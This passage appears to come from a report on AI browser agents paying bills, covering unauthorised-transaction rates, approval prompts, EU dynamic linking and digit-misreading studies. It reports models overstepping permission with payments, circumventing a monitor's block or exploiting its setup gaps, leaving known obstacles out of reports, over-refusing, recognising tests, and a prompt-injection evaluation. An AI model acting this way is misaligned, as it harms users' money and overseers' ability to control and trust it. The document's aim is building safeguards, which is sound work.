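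| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 24.6% | 33.5% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| All unintended outcomes, no policy | 18.8% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 3.4% |
| All unintended outcomes, with policy | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% | 3.0% |

The transaction rates must cover only some of the tasks, presumably those in which the agent could spend money, because Sol's rate for all unintended outcomes is lower than its rate for transactions alone.

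The written policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 81%. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5.6 models to follow such a policy, so without the text they apparently lacked a clear rule about when to stop. Developers who write their own policy should therefore test it before giving an agent access to a bank account. Astra made far fewer unauthorised transactions even without the policy, and adding it reduced them by only 37%, so much of Astra's caution evidently comes from its training.

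OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as unauthorised transactions. Sol's rate of such actions was more than five times Astra's without the policy, but 1.7 times Astra's in the setting that users get. In that setting, the rate for Terra, a cheaper model, was only 0.3 percentage points higher than Astra's.

These percentages come from tasks designed to cause mistakes, so they aren't everyday error rates. Astra's rate of 4.3% doesn't mean that it would mishandle one rent payment in 23. If one ordinary payment in 50 contained a comparable trap and the agent made no mistakes on the rest, it would mishandle about one payment in 1,200. Nobody knows how often such traps occur on banking sites, and the tests used workplace software, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The results are more useful for comparing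 models and for checking whether a safeguard works.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In a summary passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents. These tests check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. GPT-6 Astra's rates are therefore a reasonable first guess for the newer models.

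The same passage reports that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. An agent that did this in a confirmation request might ask "Shall I send €1,250.00 to your landlord?" without mentioning that the bank couldn't match the payee's name. That would count as a success in a test of recall, but the tenant would be deciding without the most important fact.

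GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves more carefully under test conditions would score better than it should, given its ordinary behaviour. thezvi therefore expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and takes similar scores for a newer and an older model as a sign that behaviour has worsened. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much this effect changes the rate of unauthorised payments.

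### Why perfect recall can coexist with unauthorised payments

GPT-5.6 Luna scored 100% for financial transactions in July's confirmation test. In September's workplace test, it made unauthorised transactions in 5.3% of cases, even with the confirmation policy. The results are compatible for several reasons, although OpenAI may have tested slightly different versions of the model.

An agent's recall depends partly on which cases the test includes. Suppose an agent always asks before an obvious payment but asks only 60% of the time when the payment is hard to recognise, as with a "Continue" button that sends money. Its recall is 98% if 5% of the test cases are hard, but 80% if half of them are. OpenAI built the workplace tasks to be difficult, so they probably contain many more hard cases.

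An agent can also ask the right question and then take the wrong action. If the tenant has two saved payees called "A. Keller", the agent may get approval to pay the landlord and then select the other one. A page that changes after approval can also lead to a wrong payment. Recall measures only whether the agent asked, so these payments don't lower it.

An agent may also treat an approval as covering more than the user agreed to. If a user approves one supplier's invoice, the agent might also pay the three others in the same folder to finish the job. *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a related tendency in coding tasks, where the new models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

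A single task can involve several payments. An agent that asks before 98% of payments has about an 8% chance of failing to ask at least once in a task with four payments. This gives banks a reason to record the payee and amount the user approved for each payment and compare them with what the agent submitted. Counting questions alone would not catch the wrong "A. Keller" or the extra invoices.

### Whether agents accept a "no"

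Asking before acting is useful only if the agent accepts the answer. Two tests in the GPT-6 Astra card come close to measuring whether an agent does this, although neither involves a user saying no.

In one test, a second model called Auto-review has just blocked an action as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything substantially similar. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in Auto-review's setup. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the block.

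In the other test, the obstacle comes from the working environment, for example an "access denied" message. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these situations had low stakes and that the test ran without its usual additional safeguards, which might have stopped many of the attempts. It wrote both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned the answers from them.

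Astra's 19% matters for banking because a bank's warnings are the same kind of obstacle. If the bank blocks the rent payment because the payee's name doesn't match, a persistent agent might edit the name or try the transfer from a different menu. The software around the agent can prevent some of this by locking the payment form after a warning or a "no" until the tenant gives a new instruction.

### Agents from other companies

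All the confirmation and refusal rates above come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Its Astra card also includes a test in which an outside company, Gray Swan, used 1,810 prompt injection attacks. Some were meant to make an agent carry out unauthorised financial transactions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures also cover data theft and other harms, so they aren't rates of unauthorised payments.

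The closest independent evidence for an Anthropic model is the rise in unsafe runs under disturbance that *RealGUINoise* measured, as described earlier. That measure also covers many kinds of harm and doesn't record whether the agent asked before acting.

Confirmation recall would be a poor way to compare companies' agents because they follow different rules. For example, Anthropic's browser agent is supposed to decline the rent payment, while Google's may hand the payment page to the user and so not need to ask a separate question. A fairer test would give every agent the same payments and record whether money left the account without the user's approval of that payee and amount. It would also need to count the legitimate payments each agent completed, since otherwise an agent that did nothing would get the best score.

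### Needless questions

The published recall scores don't measure how often an agent asks when it doesn't need to. A developer could raise the 93% recall for general confirmations by making the model ask more about everything, and the table would show the higher score but not the unnecessary questions.

The nearest published figures are for over-refusal, or declining a harmless request. On OpenAI's test for agents, the rate fell from 30% for the first Operator to 13% for the version based on o3. In a separate test of ordinary chat requests, the first Operator, which OpenAI had deliberately made especially cautious, over-refused in 45% of cases, against 10% for GPT-4o. Over-refusing differs from asking a needless question, because a refusal ends the task and a question only delays it. A developer could even reduce over-refusals by having the agent ask a needless question instead.

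Needless questions add up in long tasks. If an agent asks before 10% of harmless steps, then in a task with 100 such steps and one payment, it asks about ten needless questions for each useful one. A user who has just clicked "yes" ten times may well do the same for the payment.

Some needless questions are still worth asking. In the earlier rent example, a question about the payment saved the tenant €5 on average and cost €0.50 of their time. Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether a "Continue" button will send the money, and let *s* be the probability that it will. Asking is worthwhile when

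*s* × €5 > €0.50,

or whenever *s* is above 10%. Close to that threshold, about nine in ten questions turn out to be needless, and the agent is still right to ask them.

Reducing the agent's uncertainty is therefore better than making it less cautious. For example, the agent could use a verified record of what each button on the bank's form does.

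## What an approval must show the user

Asking for approval protects the tenant only if the tenant is able to notice a mistake that the agent has missed. The argument that a human approval catches such mistakes has four premises:

1. The agent asks before it sends the payment.
2. The prompt states what will really happen.
3. The user reads the prompt and compares it with what they wanted.
4. The bank executes the payment that the user approved.

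Confirmation recall measures how often the agent asks for approval, and we assume here that it always does. Even so, the tenant can approve one payment and make another if any of the other premises fails.

### Prompts written from the agent's belief

Suppose a tenant tells the agent to pay their landlord €1,250.00, but the amount field ends up containing €12,500.00 and the agent doesn't detect the error. It asks, "Shall I send €1,250.00 to your landlord?" The agent took that figure from its memory of the tenant's instruction, so the figure will match the instruction whatever the form contains, and even a very careful tenant would say yes.

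Having the agent look at the page again before it writes the question helps, but the model still has to read the number correctly and copy it into a sentence. Ordinary software can avoid both steps by copying the field's current value straight into the prompt. The tenant then sees €12,500.00, even if the agent is still working from a different amount. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that without such a prompt, users have to rely on the agent's possibly inaccurate report or go through the record of its actions themselves.

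Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much the source of the text shown to an approver matters by having 15 language models decide on 23 harmful and 11 harmless actions. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they had only the agent's description, and 98% when they had a card that separate software had built from the pending action.

The test included deliberately false descriptions, so it overstates how often an ordinary agent's summary would mislead. But an agent that is mistaken about the amount writes the same sentence as one that misstates it deliberately, so the approver can't tell them apart. The models also refused 16% of the harmless actions based on the cards, but none based on the descriptions. Most of these refusals were reactions to placeholder text in the test material, and without them the rate would have been about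 2%.

### Whether people read the prompt

People tend to respond less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. A reliable agent makes habituation more likely, because "yes" is nearly always the right answer to its prompts. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, a tenant who approves one rent payment a month would see a wrong one about once every eight years. If the agent also asked ten needless questions for each payment, only one prompt in 1,100 would concern a wrong payment.

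People were approving prompts without paying attention before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell as evidence that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when they resemble familiar boilerplate. It also cites 2012 work by Felt and colleagues, in which few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens for new apps. But people don't ignore every warning, and Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings found that the warnings' effect depended strongly on their design.

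Hossain and colleagues tested agents' approval prompts on 80 volunteers, who approved or denied actions involving email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions broke an instruction the user had given.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
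| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fullest prompt more than halved harmful approvals but took twice as long to answer as the short one. The benefit of reorganising the information is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. After statistical adjustment, the difference plausibly ranges from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

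A wrong amount is most like the cases where the problem was visible in the action itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved 7 of 40 such actions. On average, half the requests they saw were harmful, so they had good reason to keep checking. A tenant who sees a harmful request once every eight years will probably read less carefully.

These rates can supply the figure missing from the earlier calculation for Operator, the share of errors users catch when asked. If people caught ordinary mistakes as often as they caught harmful actions in this experiment, 2.9 serious errors per 100 tasks would remain with the short description and 1.5 with the best prompt.

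Studies of people supervising agents over a whole task also give mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with a computer-use agent. Participants missed small but consequential errors when shown a detailed display of the agent's steps. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and were more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. This added confidence could do harm when the task is a payment, since a confident tenant has less reason to check the receipt.

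In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't notice lapses in their oversight. To establish that a prompt works, a bank would therefore have to show customers some wrong payments in a test and count how many they approve, not just ask whether they read the prompt.

Supervision catches some problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs and found that, in 14 of 16 tasks, they fell for fewer of these designs when supervising an agent. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. A payment prompt should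 therefore appear while the page isn't changing and show everything the user needs in one place.

### How many prompts to show

Every prompt gives the user a chance to catch a mistake, but it also takes time and may make the user less likely to read the next one carefully. Mozannar and colleagues therefore designed Magentic-UI to interrupt its user as little as possible, and to ask for help only after its other agents had failed.

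Users who get too many prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. The paper says some users accept this risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a meaningful decision. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

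*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no evidence that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

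| When the agent asked | Prompts per person | Share of unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| When a model judged it necessary | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| According to rules the participant had set | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Participants who answered every prompt spent about 8 seconds on each, while those who answered only the prompts the model selected spent about 12 seconds. The extra time did not lead them to approve fewer unrequested actions.

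Participants who set their own rules did worst, approving two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them. The study doesn't establish why they did worse. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, or the difference may partly reflect who was in the group, since Yan recruited some of its members later. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, too short for the kind of fatigue that builds up over months.

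Which prompts remain probably matters more than how many there are. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more careless with each prompt. Asking about every action let 35% of harmful actions through, never asking let 62% through, and asking only about amounts and new payees let 31% through. Under the last policy, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt, so the remaining prompts worked well. Kodathala and colleagues invented the rate at which attention declined, and the ranking of the three policies changes with it.

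Such a selective policy would always cover bank payments. To save the user's attention for the payment, the agent can handle cookie notices and similar steps under fixed rules and show one complete prompt before the money moves.

### Dynamic linking

Reading an amount carefully is of little use if it changes afterwards. European law has required banks to guard against this since before browser agents existed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the standards for strong customer authentication, in which a bank verifies the payer with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows, such as a password; something the payer has, such as a phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. Together they produce an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

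For remote electronic payments, Article 5 adds dynamic linking. It has four requirements:

- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code the bank accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The regulation leaves the technical method to the bank. One simple method is to calculate the code from a secret key *k*, the amount *m* and the payee's account *a*:

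code = *F*(*k*, *m*, *a*).

Suppose the tenant receives a code for €1,250.00 and the amount then changes to €12,500.00. The bank calculates the code again with the new amount, gets a different result and rejects the tenant's code. To go ahead, the tenant needs a new code, and the bank has to show the new amount with it.

The calculation offers no protection if the form already contained €12,500.00 when the agent clicked "Confirm", because the bank then issues a valid code for that amount. The tenant can still catch the mistake, but only by reading the amount the bank has to display.

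Dynamic linking also covers only the amount and the payee, so a wrong date doesn't invalidate the code. When a customer approves several payments at once, Article 5 ties the code to their total and to the list of payees. If an agent swapped the amounts of the tenant's €1,250.00 rent and €80.00 electricity bill in the same batch, the total would still be €1,330.00 and the payees would be the same, so the regulation wouldn't require the code to fail.

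The exemption for trusted payees lets banks skip the code for a payment of any amount. A tenant who pays through an agent should therefore keep the landlord off the trusted list, because otherwise a payment of €12,500.00 might need no code. Other exemptions cover later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, remote payments of up to €30, and payments that the bank's own analysis rates as low-risk.

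These rules will remain in force for some time, because most provisions of a new payments package will not apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled a vote on the package for 14 December 2026.

### Tying the agent's approval to the payment

Dynamic linking protects the bank's code, but not the approval the tenant gave the agent earlier. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for building agents. They were able to test whether approvals were tied to exact details in eight of the packages, and in four of those the action could still change after the user had approved it.

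Their own design applies the principle of dynamic linking to every detail of an action, in five steps:

1. Software on a separate machine, which the agent can't control, turns the proposed action into a standard record.
2. It calculates a digest of the record, a short string that changes if any detail changes.
3. It builds an approval card from the record and displays it on the user's phone.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest.
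5. The software executes the stored record, ignoring any newer version from the agent.

Each approval expires after a time and works only once. In scripted tests, attempts to change an action after approval always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to the action's details, and never succeeded with this design. Another test used false descriptions on a simulated approver that compared the prompt with the task. It approved 54% of harmful actions with prompts written by the agent and 3% with the card. The simulated approver compares details more reliably than any person would, so the 3% is a best case.

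A less reliable simulated approver let through 20% of harmful actions when the prompt showed only the payee and the amount, and 6% when it showed the full card. This is a reason to show more than dynamic linking requires. Showing the card on a separate phone instead of a trusted display on the user's computer made no measurable difference. But none of the tests interfered with the computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help.

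Approval prompts are harder to build for a browser agent because it acts by clicking, and a click doesn't specify an amount or payee. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using ordinary software to read the recipient, amount and destination website from the DOM before the agent submits the form. A card shows these details in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't alter them, and "Deny" is the most prominent button.

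The software also compares the recipient and the amount with the user's instruction and flags any value the user never mentioned. In the rent example, €12,500.00 would get a warning. When the agent submits the form, the software reads the outgoing request and cancels it if the recipient or the amount differs from what the user approved.

The researchers tested the card with five models on 24 scenarios, 13 harmful and 11 legitimate, though three of the models ran only some of the scenarios.

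| Approval method | Harmful actions completed | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| A prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| The Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The prompt based on the label barely helped because a label such as "Save draft" can be wrong about what the button does. The 0% comes from a simulated user that automatically refused everything the card flagged, so it shows that the card flagged the harmful actions, but not that a person would have heeded the warnings. Irshad and colleagues also report that the card stopped a payment whose recipient changed after approval, but they leave systematic tests of changing pages to future work.

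The design would need to be adapted somewhat for the rent payment. The agent types the amount on the first screen but sends the payment from a dialog on the third. By then the bank may have stored the details, so the form around the "Confirm" button may contain no amount for the software to read. The software would have to take the amount from the bank's review page and compare it with what the agent entered earlier.

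Irshad and colleagues reduce amounts to their digits before comparing them. If this also removes the decimal point, €1,250.00 and €125,000 both become 125000. A banking version should compare amounts as numbers by converting each to cents, and check the currency separately.

The tenant should see both the agent's confirmation prompt and the bank's authentication message, and the amount should be the same in each. Either one can reveal mistakes that the other can't. The software around the agent has the tenant's instruction but has to infer from the page what the bank will do. The bank has the exact details of the payment it is about to execute but doesn't have the tenant's instruction.

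### Fields for the rent payment

The approval prompt for the rent payment should contain the following fields. Software should fill in all of them except the tenant's instruction, using the payment itself rather than the agent's memory or summary.

| Field | What the tenant should see | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay my landlord €1,250.00 for this month's rent", word for word | The agent misunderstood the task |
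| Action | Send a bank transfer, with the bank's web address | A button does more than its label suggests |
| Amount | €1,250.00 | The form contains €12,500.00 |
| Payee | Anna Keller, with her full account number | The agent picked another payee with the same name |
| Paying account | The tenant's current account | The money would come from savings |
| Fee and total | No fee, €1,250.00 in total | The agent accepted a paid transfer |
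| Date and frequency | Today, once only | The payment is a standing order |
| Reference | "Rent December" | The landlord can't match the payment |
| Bank warnings | The result of the payee-name check and any other notice | The agent left out a problem |
| Validity | One payment, within the next five minutes | The agent reuses an old approval |

If the software can't find a value, the field should read "unknown". An empty or missing field is easy to overlook, and a guess would bring back the problem of prompts based on what the agent believes. The amount and payee should appear at the top in large type, with any difference from the user's instruction highlighted beside them. The buttons should be labeled with their actions, such as "Send €1,250.00" and "Don't send".

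The confirmation prompt doesn't need the agent's own explanation. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believed the agent's text whenever it was visible. This approver let through 54% of harmful actions when the approval card included the explanation, the same share as with no card, and 5% when the card left it out. The language models acting as approvers did about equally well with and without the explanation.

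Software should also block actions that clearly contradict the tenant's instruction, rather than rely on the tenant to notice them. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that compared each action with the user's instruction and blocked violations and cases it couldn't judge. It reduced the share of test runs in which one agent carried out a harmful action from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. If the tenant asked the agent to pay €1,250.00 and the form contains €12,500.00, the software should stop the payment and have the agent correct the amount before showing the tenant an approval prompt.

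## How agents misread amounts on financial pages

A payment form can end up with the wrong amount because the agent misreads a digit, misunderstands a number it read correctly, or types the right number into a field that changes it. These mistakes can look the same on the bank's review page, but a fix for one often doesn't prevent the others.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar division for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Its framework separately records the exact characters on the page, the value they represent and the business meaning of that value. A browser agent also writes numbers, so it can enter them incorrectly as well as misread them.

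| Kind of error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the wrong characters | The agent reads "1,250.00" on the landlord's invoice as "1,260.00" | The landlord gets €10 too much |
| Giving the right characters the wrong meaning | The agent takes "1.250" on a German page to mean 1.25 | The amount is wrong by a factor of 1,000 |
| Entering the right amount wrongly | The agent types "1250" into a field that treats the last two digits as cents | The form contains €12.50 |

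In the rent example, the tenant states the amount, so the agent reads amounts only to check the form, the balance and the fees. If the tenant instead asked it to pay the amount on the landlord's latest invoice, an agent that misread the invoice would enter the wrong payment amount.

### How a vision model sees digits

A vision model first cuts a screenshot into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes it, called a visual token, and the rest of the model works with these tokens instead of the pixels. With patches 16 pixels wide, a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels gives 80 × 50 = 4,000 patches. Some models then merge neighbouring patches, so each token covers a larger area.

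If the digits on a page are 8 pixels wide, two fit side by side in one patch, and the model has to recover both from the same token. An amount can also start partway through a patch, so that a patch boundary cuts through a digit. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), which tests how well models read grids, found that accuracy fell as cells crossed more patch boundaries. Small digits in printed amounts probably cause similar difficulties.

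Many AI services also shrink large screenshots, because every additional token takes computing time. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the patches. Digits shrink from 12 pixels high to 6, and a decimal point shrinks from 2 pixels wide to one. This harms amounts more than words, because a model can often guess a blurred letter from the rest of the word, but it can't use the other digits in "1,250.00" to tell whether the 5 is really a 6.

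*Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured how large text has to be for current models to read it. On the smallest images, 6 pixels or less was enough for every model. Most settings shrank the two largest images, so the text in them had to be larger. On those images, a "native" setting kept 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard one, or about three times as many in total. But the study appears to count a size as readable once a model gets half the text right, which is far too low a standard for a payment.

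Models can recognise text at sizes too small for them to use it reliably. In *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), the share of text that the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B recognised rose from 49% to 86% as characters grew from 9 to 15 pixels high. At 15 pixels, it answered 64% of questions correctly from the image and 79% from its own transcript. Its accuracy from the image reached 81% only at 24 pixels, which took 2.6 times as many visual tokens. Larger models in the same family recognised more text but had just as much trouble using it. A banking agent should therefore write out the amount, its label and its currency before deciding what to do with them.

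Zooming in helps agents read amounts, up to a point. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that very small fonts made text harder for models to use and that sizes of 32 to 48 points usually improved results, while larger text sometimes made them slightly worse by changing the layout. On a bank's website, zooming in can also push a column heading out of view, so the agent sees a sharp number without its label. The agent should enlarge the whole row together with its heading.

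### When page text differs from the screen

An agent that reads text from the DOM gets the exact characters, so a small font can't make it misread a 5 as a 6. But that text may not match what the customer sees.

A page can hold two copies of the account summary, one for phones and one for computers, and hide whichever doesn't fit the screen. If a script updates only the visible copy, the hidden one keeps an old balance, which an agent reading the tree may pick up. The agent's copy of the tree can also be out of date, for example if someone has filled in a form field since it was made.

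Sites also split amounts across elements. A page might show €1,250 in large type with the cents, "00", small and raised beside it, and put the two parts in separate DOM elements. Software that joins them without a decimal point produces "1,25000", and if it also drops the comma, the agent reads €125,000.

A stylesheet can add a minus sign or colour a payment red without changing the page's text, so an agent that reads only the text may not be able to tell whether "1,250.00" is money in or money out. It can catch many of these problems by comparing the DOM with a screenshot, since the two tend to fail in different ways.

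### Tests of digit reading

In the January 2025 tests that revealed Operator's trouble copying long strings, Operator also succeeded in creating a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI attributed such failures to Operator's reliance on screenshots and a cursor. Those results are nearly two years old, and more recent studies have directly tested how agents read financial figures.

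*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 systems on converting images of 859 pages from financial documents into text. Human annotators had marked 9,481 important facts, and an AI judge checked whether the text preserved each one. Converting "(1,200)" to "1,200" counted as an error, because the parentheses mark a negative number.

| System | Numbers preserved | Currencies and units preserved |
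|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5, a specialised document reader | 98.76% | 54.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.59% | 97.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.24% | 97.65% |
| GPT-5 | 66.83% | 92.35% |

Some of the commercial models left out parts of the page, so GPT-5's low score doesn't mean it misread a third of the digits. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about one number in 71. MinerU2.5 did slightly better with numbers but lost nearly half of the currencies and units, such as "thousand", and a correct number is of little use without them. General measures of text accuracy can hide such problems. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored slightly higher than Llama 4 Maverick on similarity to the original text, but preserved 7.22 percentage points fewer of the marked facts.

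Newer models still misread digits when the image is poor. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents 70 questions about scanned US Treasury records. The agents had to find the right document, read it with an online text-recognition service or their own tools, and give an exact figure. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 64.8% of attempts correct. Misread digits were the main cause of 36% of all failures. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones, most often because an agent took an 8 for a 6 or a 9. In one question, 16 of 30 attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45 instead of $6,679,298,407.45, a $2,000 error from a single wrong digit.

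Digits on an app's screen are much sharper, and agents seem to read them well. In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked by hand every step of 62 failed tasks in a simulated shopping app full of prices, discounts and quantities. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had made one reading error in 1,287 steps. Almost all the failures came from what the agents did with the numbers, such as comparing or adding them. But many steps presumably didn't depend on a number, so this isn't an error rate per amount. Some prices may also have reached the agents as text, because their interface was adapted from M3A, an earlier phone agent that gives the model a text list of items on the screen as well as a screenshot.

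Long numbers are still harder to read than prices. The research model in *Let ViT Speak* (2026) recognised most of the characters on a receipt, but its smallest version failed on the tax number and the international bank account number. A payment agent should therefore choose a saved payee or copy the account number as text, rather than read it from an image.

Models may also write what they expect to see. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) changed some of the words in printed documents and asked 15 systems to copy the pages exactly. When the letters of English words were scrambled, Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original spelling. Qwen3.5-4B restored it for 27% of the altered words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model trained to read documents, for 59%. Traditional text-recognition programs, which have no language model to suggest a likelier word, never did. On a payment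 page, a model that makes this error could copy the payee "Anna Kellner" as "Anna Keller", hiding the difference that a name check should reveal. An agent that expects €1,250.00 might also overlook an extra zero, but Lee and colleagues tested only words.

None of these studies measured how often agents get amounts wrong on live banking pages. A typical bank page looks more like the shopping app than a blurry scan, so most amounts on it are probably easy to read at normal size. Agents are more likely to misread digits in a scanned invoice, a dense statement or a screenshot that a service has shrunk.

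### Decimal points and thousands separators

An agent that reads every character correctly can still get the amount wrong by a factor of 1,000. Germany and much of continental Europe use a full stop to separate thousands and a comma to mark decimals, while English-speaking countries do the opposite.

| On the page | German format | English format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.250 | One thousand two hundred and fifty | One and a quarter |
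| 1,250 | One and a quarter | One thousand two hundred and fifty |
| 1.250,00 | One thousand two hundred and fifty | Not a valid number |
| 1,250.00 | Not a valid number | One thousand two hundred and fifty |

When a number contains both a comma and a period, the last one marks the decimals. When it contains only one of them, the agent has to use other clues. Euro amounts rarely have three decimal places, so "1.250" next to a euro sign almost certainly means 1,250. The same characters in an exchange rate probably mean 1.25. Other amounts on the page are a better clue than its language, because the English version of a German bank's site may keep German number formats. If the page also lists an electricity bill of "80,00", the comma marks the decimals.

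Ordinary software makes this mistake too. JavaScript's parseFloat function, which turns text into a number, reads from the left and stops at the first character it can't use, so it turns "1.250,00" into 1.25 and "1,250.00" into 1 without raising an error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar fault in a program that graded a model's answers in Greek, which uses the same number format as German. Of six answers with a full stop between the thousands, the program wrongly marked five as incorrect. It also removed the comma from decimals, turning "3,5" into 35. Tests with English-format numbers would not have revealed either problem, so developers should test any program that checks payments with amounts in both formats.

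Language models seem to understand the German number format better than they write it. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same 336 sums in six number formats. When the models could answer in any format, most of the large ones did fairly well, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. When they had to answer in the format of the question, they did best with the English format and worst with the German one. The researchers estimated that switching from the English to the German format reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 90%.

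One likely reason is that models see less of the German format in training. In four large collections of training text, 63% of the numbers that fitted only one of the six formats were in the English format and 7% were in the German one. Many strings that looked like thousands in the German format were internet addresses. Telling the models what each separator meant barely helped, but showing them two worked examples improved performance by 20–60%. The large models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are several generations old.

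Small models also make mistakes with number formats when they translate. In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) had five small language models translate sentences containing numbers between English and German. Three of the models were designed for translation. Kaye gave each translated number up to two points, one for the correct value and one for the correct format. The best model earned 92.2% of the points when translating into German and 87.9% into English. Explaining the rules to it changed these scores by less than one percentage point. A tenant who has the browser translate a German bank's pages may therefore see wrong amounts.

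A developer can avoid most of these problems by storing the rent as a whole number of cents, 125000, and having ordinary software, rather than the model, convert it to the format the bank's form requires, including any comma.

### Signs, labels and timing

Banks also mark money leaving an account in different ways. A payment of €1,250.00 may appear as "−1,250.00", "1,250.00−" or "(1,250.00)", or in a separate debit column with no sign. In one of Lonkar's examples, a payroll payment appears in parentheses, and software that records it as a positive number gets its direction wrong. If an agent makes this mistake with last month's rent, it may conclude that the landlord sent the money back and that the tenant has to pay again. The balance beside the transaction would show the error. If the account held €3,000.00 before the rent, it would hold €1,750.00 afterwards, rather than the €4,250.00 that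 a refund would produce.

Sometimes a page shows several correct amounts and the agent picks the wrong one. Suppose the tenant's account page lists the following figures.

| Label | Amount | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Current balance | €1,900.00 | Completed transactions only |
| Pending payments | −€700.00 | Card payments the bank hasn't yet processed |
| Available balance | €1,200.00 | What the tenant can spend now |

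An agent that looks only at the current balance will conclude that the tenant can easily afford the rent, although the account is €50 short. Banks also define these labels differently. If the tenant has a €500 overdraft, one bank may include it in the available balance and show €1,700.00, while another lists it separately. At the first bank, the agent could pay the rent without noticing that €50 of it was borrowed.

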